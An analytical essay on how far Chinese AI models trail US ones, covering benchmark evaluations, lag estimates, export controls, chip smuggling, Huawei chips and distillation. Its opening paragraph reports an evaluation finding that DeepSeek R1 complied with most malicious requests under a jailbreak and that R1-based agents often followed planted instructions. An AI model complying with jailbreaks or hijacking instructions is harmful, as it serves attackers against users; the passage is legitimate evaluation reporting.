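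CAISI also found that the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safety training), compared with 8% for the US models. AI agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

The announcement included no estimate of the lag, but it quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". It also described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A reader could reasonably question whether an agency with that brief would choose neutral tests.

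CAISI (2026) answered some of this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. It chose its tests before seeing the results. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same score, so it probably had not set the model up badly. The table shows seven of the nine tests, and the other two are mathematics contests with results similar to those in the first row.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
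|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (research problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, private (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

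V4 trails GPT-5.5 by three to seven points in the first four rows and by 33 to 39 in the last three. DeepSeek's technical report relied on tests that V4 did well on, where it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used a simpler version of Epoch's method, which estimates a difficulty for each task but not a separate slope. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means about 14 times the odds, so it should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving.

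The eight-month gap depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. It weighted five subjects equally, but two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each. As a result, the three of the nine tests on which V4 did badly carry half of the weight. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private.

But keeping such a test private also makes it useful, since nobody can train a model on tasks they haven't seen. If DeepSeek had aimed its training at the public tests, we would expect small gaps on those and large ones on hidden tests. The same pattern could also have an innocent explanation. Leading models already score near the maximum on several public tests, which leaves no room for a large gap, and the hidden tests are harder and of a different kind. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

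Cyberattack tests by Britain's AI Security Institute lend some support to CAISI's figure. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the institute's results from 70 narrow tests. V4 scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The institute estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It found a somewhat longer lag on attacks that take many steps.

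CAISI reached similar verdicts on other Chinese developers. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, and in July 2026 it called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026), but it placed both behind the leading US models.

### Four months or eight

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is nearly the same comparison as China versus the US, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed.

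The average score gap over the same period was eight points. Epoch compares that to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch's and CAISI's estimates of the lag can both be right, because they count from different dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with 150 points, and no US model was clearly better until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Epoch's rule for China counts from November, so a model that equals GPT-5 in April 2026 is five months behind. CAISI counts from the release of GPT-5 and gets eight months.

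Both rules are valid. Epoch's is based on when the frontier moved on, and CAISI's on the age of the American model that a Chinese one can replace. The definition of lag above is closer to CAISI's rule, so Epoch's four months is a low estimate.

### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model up to then. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with the earlier belief in Washington and Silicon Valley that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

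Some of the evidence for this view came from sources other than votes and public tests. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the Chinese model of that name 57 points on the company's general index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the company's private test of long office tasks, K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574.

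K3 did much worse elsewhere. It solved about 39% of the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some US models solved close to 90%. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing working attacks on software, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. CAISI's overall cyber rating for K3 is uncertain because it is based on this single benchmark of 41 tasks.

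scaling01 worked out K3's lag on two indices. On Artificial Analysis's index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months. But agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and these were K3's strengths. From the early results that were available, scaling01 also calculated an unofficial score on Epoch's index of 155.5, with a likely range of 154 to 158. That puts K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that this score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so K3 was about as good as one would have predicted before it came out. *On Kimi K3* puts the overall lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess, and adds that the months are "denser" than they used to be, since more progress now fits into each one.

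The table collects these readings and gives the lag as a range because a Chinese score usually falls between two US ones. The scores come from slightly different editions of the index.

| Date | Best US model on release | Best Chinese model | Score gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | R1, 139.3 | 3.3 | 1.1–4.3 |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 | 8.0–8.8 |
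| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 | 5.1–6.5 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | Kimi K3, 155.5 (unofficial) | 4.5 | 4.4–5.3 |

In the year and a half from R1 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 11 points a year and the best US score by about 12, so the gap between them changed little.

Then the US models pulled away. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). US models had gained 14 points in five months, as much as in a year of the earlier trend. Epoch changed its statistical method at about the same time, but this moved the scores of newer models by only about a point on average.

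Moonshot responded with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth on the company's index, with 55 points. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on that index from 12 points to three. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind again. Its score had dropped to 46 or 47, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had also changed its scale, so new US models may explain only part of the difference. EconoTimes also cites a new "Progress Index" on which K3.1 Pro reached the level of a US model after 93 days, but does not name the US model or the tests.

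K3.1 Pro has no Epoch score, so China's position on that index in late 2026 can only be estimated. If Chinese scores kept rising at 11 points a year after K3, K3.1 Pro would have scored 158 or 159 in October. GPT-5.5 had reached that level in April, so the lag would have been about six months, much as before. But the score gap to Fable 5.2 would have been over 15 points, more than three times the gap in July. At the same pace, a Chinese model would not reach 174 for about another 18 months.

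The measured lag is how long ago US models reached the level that Chinese models have just reached. After a sudden US advance, Chinese models can take much longer than that to reach the new US level. For cybersecurity, the gap was measured directly in October. On a version of Epoch's index for that field, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, which put it six to seven months behind closed models, while the best US models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

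### Whether R1 shortened the lag

The readings do not show that R1 shortened the lag, because Chinese models did not stay closer to the US frontier after January 2025 than they had been just before. The lag was shorter on the day of R1's release than at any later point in the table. It grew to more than eight months by the end of 2025, and even K3 did not bring it back to its level at R1's release.

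Most of the fall in the gap from 14 months happened between May 2024 and January 2025. Some of the fall before R1 came from faster US progress, which made each point of difference on Epoch's index worth fewer months. DeepSeek's preview model had roughly matched o1-preview in mathematics ten weeks after o1-preview came out. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max is better evidence for Chinese AI in general, because it isn't a reasoning model and came out eight days after R1, too soon to have benefited from R1's published method. It scores 133.0 on Epoch's index, a level that US models had passed between June and September 2024, so it was 4.5 to 7.3 months behind. That is close to where Chinese models stood through most of the following two years.

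R1 trailed by less than this because reasoning models were still new. It may have helped other Chinese laboratories keep pace later, since they could all read the paper, but American laboratories could read it too. The British institute found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed in 2026, too late to credit to R1 with any confidence.

R1 mainly revealed a lag that was already well under a year. The two-year figure was wrong even before investors noticed any DeepSeek release. The longest lag Epoch has measured is 14 months, and it ended in May 2024. Since then DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all come within a year of the US frontier on several kinds of test. Counting from the day OpenAI first showed o3 adds a few months to the longest of these later lags, bringing it to little more than a year.

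## Whether export controls were holding China back

Since mid-2024 Chinese models have trailed American ones by little more than a year at most, so US export controls did not keep China two years behind. They may still have kept it further behind than it would otherwise have been. The argument that they were holding China back has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Export controls reduce the compute available to Chinese developers.
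2. Developers with less compute make weaker models.
3. Chinese developers cannot make up the difference in other ways.
4. Chinese models therefore stay far behind for as long as the controls last.

A rough calculation shows how severe the shortage would have to be. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites two estimates by Epoch AI in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Better methods make the same compute go three times as far each year, and the amount of compute grows 4.6 times a year. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute and learns of new methods at the same time. It reaches the rival's present level once its own improvements add up to a factor of ten:

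lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Even a tenfold compute shortage produces a two-year lag only if Chinese compute stops growing. In that case only the methods improve, so the lag is log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years, and it would grow by about 17 months for each further year of American compute growth. If the Chinese developer's compute grows as fast as its rival's, the yearly improvement is a factor of 3 × 4.6 = 13.8, and the lag is under 11 months.

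### The rules and the chips

The US government announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described part of the strategy as an attempt to "strangle" the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Link speed matters because developers split a large model over many chips, which must constantly exchange results. The rule barred Nvidia's best chip of the time, the A100, and its successor, the H100.

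Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew some of these fuses to slow the A100's links without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100 that took a little more engineering.

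Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes the main change, which was to drop link speed as a test. After that, slowing a fast chip's links no longer made it legal to export. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this includes chips rarely used for AI.

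| Nvidia chip | Compared with the H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Previous generation | Legal until October 2022 |
| H100 | n/a | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800 | Previous generation, slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | Same processing power, slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 15% of the processing power, fast memory | Legal until April 2025, then only with a licence |
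| H200 | More and faster memory | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Blackwell series, such as the GB300 | Next generation | Barred |

DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. It would have had reason to hide any use of H100s, and some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on them. But the analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow links, such as the H800.

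The number of chip-hours is plausible too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so training V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing this by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives 343 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is about a third of an H800's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a well-run cluster. DeepSeek may also have owned H100s, but it did not need them to train V3.

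### What V3 and R1 cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the training into 2,664,000 chip-hours of pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, the training that turns it into a model that answers questions. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, salaries, data collection and the cost of running the finished model for users. The $2 is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek used its own cluster.

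Many people took this figure for the cost of R1. An AFP story in Prothom Alo, *DeepSeek’s ‘Sputnik moment’ exposes holes in US chip curbs*, reported that R1's developers claimed to have built it for $5.6 million. DeepSeek first gave a figure for R1 in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company reported running 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and using another 5,000 chip-hours to create training examples. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. By this method, V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million, not counting trials on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used A100s.

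The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger estimate of $1.63 billion for what DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent on servers. Citing anonymous sources, it counted at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Notional rent for V3's final training | Earlier experiments, staff, data |
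| $294,000 | Notional rent for the training that produced R1 from V3 | V3 itself, trials on a smaller model |
| $1.63 billion | Purchase of all servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Buildings, running costs |

All three figures can be right. SemiAnalysis's estimate works out at about $27,000 per chip, so buying the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $56 million. That is ten times the notional rent because V3 used the chips for only two months and they last for years. The other 58,000 or so chips were available for trading, experiments and serving users.

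The small figures therefore do not mean that a newcomer with $6 million could have made V3. The policy researchers Heim and Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in late January 2025 that DeepSeek may have needed many chips to learn how to use few. High-Flyer already had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had that many, all of them large technology companies.

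### How DeepSeek saved compute

The sparse expert layers made the largest difference. Because V3 uses only a few of its experts for each token, it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses all its parameters. (Such a model would also be somewhat better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.)

The design slows down when the router sends most tokens to a few experts, because the other chips must wait for the ones that hold those experts. Developers usually corrected this with a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered this number slightly for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks but not how much their output counts, so it interferes less with what the model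 learns.

DeepSeek also compressed the memory the model needs for attention, the mechanism by which it uses information from earlier tokens. A standard model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text, and long chains of reasoning can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores one short list of numbers per token and calculates the keys and values from it. In each layer it keeps 576 numbers per token, whereas a standard design of the same dimensions would keep 32,768. The saving matters less in pre-training than in running the model for users and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write long answers.

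The third method was to calculate with shorter numbers. Developers commonly used 16 bits per number, but DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with eight. Each number then takes half the memory, and an H800 can do about twice as many operations a second. But eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so rounding errors may build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. It also gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one large value would not cause the small ones around it to round to zero. The technical report describes V3 as the first extremely large model on which this was shown to work.

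Another technique, DualPipe, dealt with the slow links directly by scheduling work so that a chip calculates with one batch of data while another is in transit. DeepSeek reports that nearly all communication then took place while the chips were calculating.

These methods count against the third premise, because they made up for a good part of the shortage. But DeepSeek published them, and according to CSIS, American companies were soon adapting them. Heim and Huang write that such a discovery lets a developer with few chips catch up to what others have already achieved, and lets a developer with many chips go further. If everyone becomes three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth as many chips as its rival still has a tenth as much effective compute.

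### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because Chinese engineers had to find better methods while American engineers had so much compute that they felt little pressure to use it well. Once China could make advanced chips itself, it would have both the chips and the methods. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told AFP that the chip shortage had "forced the DeepSeek team to train more efficient models" and that the controls were ineffective at stopping other countries from developing frontier models.

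One reply is that models were getting cheaper to train anyway. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND, gives two long-term rates. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. Over that time, the two trends together would cut the cost of training a model like GPT-4 by a factor of 11, from the common estimate of $79 million to $7 million. V3 cost $5.6 million and was somewhat better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was only slightly ahead of the trend.

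Lin and Heim also argue that if scarcity were good for innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. Instead, the leaders are companies that have spent over $500 million on chips. Scarcity gives engineers a reason to save compute, but it also leaves them less for the experiments that show how to save it.

According to CSIS, High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, was obsessed with efficient computing before the US restricted chip exports, because trading firms make money by being faster than their rivals. CSIS adds that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it did not sell to China went to a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. Lifting the controls would have given China more compute and American developers less.

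The shortage clearly influenced what DeepSeek worked on. A company with H100s would have had much less reason to write software to work around slow links between chips. But sparse experts and lower-precision numbers save money on any chip, so it is doubtful that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive overall, and Brookings offers no comparison with a similar company that had plenty of chips. Ding's second point is harder to dismiss, because R1 did show that the controls as they stood could not prevent a Chinese company from roughly matching the best model on sale. The controls could still have delayed that result.

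DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence for the first premise, because Liang knew what DeepSeek would have bought without the controls, and he was speaking six months before the debate over what R1 meant for them.

In another often-quoted remark, Liang said that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. This was a gap in technique, and DeepSeek later closed much of it. CSIS treats the fourfold figure as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, but Liang's explanation shows that it does not measure the effect of the controls.

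### Whether the controls had yet to bite

Heim and Huang think people judged the controls too early. China was still running data centres from before October 2023, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. They think the controls would be tested when the Chinese centres needed replacing, or when a frontier model required 100,000 chips.

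The reasoning behind the export controls allowed for a delay from the start. In October 2023 the research firm Rhodium Group wrote that the US was "wagering that time and innovation are on its side". Defenders of a failing policy can always ask for more time, but the claim that these controls need longer to work can be tested against Heim and Huang's figure of 100,000 chips.

Some analysts expect export controls to hurt Chinese developers first in ways that tests of their best models do not measure. AI companies typically spend 60 to 80% of their compute on running models for users. A developer short of chips can still gather enough for one good training run, as DeepSeek did, but it has to turn users away and run fewer experiments. Reasoning models make the shortage worse because they write thousands of tokens for each problem and developers use their solutions to train the next model.

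DeepSeek's experience after the release fits this account. So many people tried R1 that the service broke down repeatedly and DeepSeek stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of chips a far more likely cause. If so, the controls held China back more than the lag between the best Chinese and American models suggests.

Chips leaking past the export controls are a separate explanation for China's success. If the controls had merely not had time to work, China's chip shortage should grow without further action, whereas if chips were leaking, it should grow only when enforcement improves.

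CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy nearly equivalent chips. By early 2024, large-scale smuggling was well under way. In mid-2024 reporters interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed sales worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers fooled inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. In one fiscal year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 2% of its products by value went there. Many companies bill through Singapore for ordinary reasons, so this gap is not a measure of smuggling.

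Slow rule-making also let more hardware reach China. In July 2024, news came out that the US planned to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to read and write data quickly. The restriction didn't take effect until December, and Lin and Heim think China stockpiled the memory in the meantime.

They also wanted the US to stop sales of the H20. That chip is slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it good at running models, which is the use they expected the controls to constrain. The US began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then promised in July to grant them. Chinese regulators responded by questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it, so from then on China's shortage was partly self-imposed.

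The US relaxed its rules further in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials stopped refusing licences by default for chips such as the H200 and began to judge each application separately. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply and had to let a US laboratory test the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have had.

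The years since R1 are not a clean test of the "not yet" argument, because the rules did not simply tighten after October 2023, and a Chinese company that did well in 2026 may have been using old chips, smuggled ones or legal new ones.

### Huawei's chips

If Chinese companies could buy equally good chips at home, American controls would no longer limit their compute. The main candidate is Huawei's Ascend series. The chipmaker SMIC produces advanced chips for Huawei. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Huawei released a phone in September 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese factories at 14 nanometres or above.

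Huawei also had outside help. Reports in October 2024 revealed that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies for it. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit.)

In February 2025 RAND still rated Huawei as uncompetitive. Huawei's Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as the first Ascend 910, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia chips, which Lin and Heim took as a sign that Huawei's chips were too few and too weak, and that its software was also inadequate.

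By mid-2026 Huawei had made progress with post-training, one part of training a model. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's announcement that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, while methods that need less computing adjust only a few. A technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), covers post-training of the same family of models on Ascend machines.

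Refining a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips is a real achievement, but it is little evidence that the chips can handle pre-training, which takes much more compute. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, and even R1's long reinforcement learning added only about 5%. Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running finished models but were struggling with training, which is far more complex.

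Huawei's software was another weakness. Most AI software is written for Nvidia chips, so developers have to rewrite it for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (July 2026) examined the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. That version is a separate codebase with only some of the original's features, and the selection varies between releases.

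DeepSeek has since done much of this work itself. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Ascend chips in early December.

In the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software mature and say the two companies need each other because DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading laboratory of its own to prove that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. Supply may be the harder problem, since only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei therefore sells many weaker variants of the same chip.

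Pre-training on Huawei chips was still only a plan in late 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats a Chinese newspaper's report based on unnamed industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives the chip and the year. If DeepSeek trains a competitive V5 this way, the first premise will be much weaker. Nearly two years after R1, DeepSeek's preparations mainly show how much it wants an alternative to Nvidia. They also suggest that the controls have a long-term downside for the US, since DeepSeek's engineers are now improving Huawei's software.

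### Chips in other countries

From the beginning of the export controls, Chinese companies rented access to chips they could not import. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlyTek, a Chinese company that used A100 chips through cloud providers. Such rentals were hard to stop because US export law deals with shipments of goods and applies less clearly to remote use of a computer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote use, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

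Foreign subsidiaries gave Chinese companies another way to obtain restricted chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system introduced in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Quartz (2026), this created doubt about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still needed a licence for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office published guidance that such subsidiaries did need a licence, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2026). Nobody has established how many chips Chinese companies obtained in the intervening year.

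The clearest allegation concerns Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the US frontier in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in July that its developer, Moonshot, had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios published no evidence for the claim, and his government has an interest in the matter. If the claim is true, K3 does not prove that a developer can approach the frontier without the best American chips.

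The US closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the new rule would prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers.

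The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. H800s have the same processing power, so the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 would be nearly three times the threshold.

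Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt them. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company releases a major model about every six months, and that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes a sudden threat to methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

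This supports the first two premises and the claim that the controls leaked. A company that would need twice as long without foreign chips has been using them heavily. However, the sources are anonymous, and Moonshot would gain from sounding vulnerable if that helped soften the rule.

Doubling the interval between releases would not by itself bring back a two-year lag. Moonshot's newest model is on average three months old with a release every six months, and six months old with a release every year. If each new model were still as close to the American ones at release, Moonshot's average lag would grow by only three months. The larger risk is that Moonshot would also have less compute for each model.

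It will also be hard to tell what caused any slowdown. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

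Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so some can continue serving them until mid-February 2027. No model released by early December 2026 can be evidence of the rule's effect.

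## Whether Chinese laboratories copy or invent

Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5 suggests that some Chinese developers have relied on American models as well as American chips. The imitation assumption is the stronger claim that Chinese developers reproduce American models and methods and originate few important ones. People arguing over whether R1 fits this description often conflate four things, and the evidence differs for each.

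### Theft, distillation, reproduction and invention

| Route | What the developer starts with | Evidence in R1's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A rival's finished model | None published |
| Distillation | A rival's answers, used as training text | Some OpenAI text in the training data; deliberate use disputed |
| Reproduction | The knowledge that something can be done, perhaps with a hint of how | Clear, since OpenAI had shown o1 four months earlier |
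| Invention | An open problem | Clear for parts of the method |

Someone who steals a rival's model weights can run the model the same day without training anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US agencies that have accused DeepSeek all describe distillation, not the theft of weights. Employees can also steal methods, but a company that receives a stolen method still has to train a model with it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

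Distillation usually means buying answers from another company's model and training on them. American companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models this way, so a customer who does so breaks a contract. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but he knows of no action against any smaller model builder.

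AI laboratories commonly reproduce one another's work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were also following OpenAI, so if following o1 makes DeepSeek an imitator, they are imitators too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

### What was new in DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek published two of its best-known methods in the first half of 2024, before OpenAI showed o1. Both improve on American work published in 2017. Group relative policy optimization, the rule that compares each answer with the rest of its group, simplifies a method from OpenAI researchers. The compressed attention memory that V3 uses builds on attention, which comes from a Google paper. American laboratories also build on each other's papers, so this is no reason to call DeepSeek's methods copies.

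R1-Zero is a harder case because OpenAI already had a reasoning model. OpenAI had said that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning but had not explained how. Outsiders could not tell whether the training needed human-written solutions, a score for every step or a search through possible continuations. R1-Zero showed that checking the final answer is enough if the base model is good enough. OpenAI may well have known this. Ball thinks DeepSeek found an algorithm similar to OpenAI's because the idea was fairly simple. If so, DeepSeek was the first to publish a method that OpenAI had already discovered.

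Other researchers quickly took up the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". The leading American companies rarely publish how they train their models, so it is harder to tell what they adopted. The think tank CSIS reported that American companies were soon adapting DeepSeek's efficiency methods. That is reasonable evidence against the assumption that Chinese laboratories copy rather than invent, though a list of which companies use which methods would be better.

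Chinese laboratories kept working on efficiency after R1. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits the laboratories with algorithms that cut the calculations for attention by a factor of ten.

Some American developers now train on the outputs of Chinese models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model itself, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' outputs.

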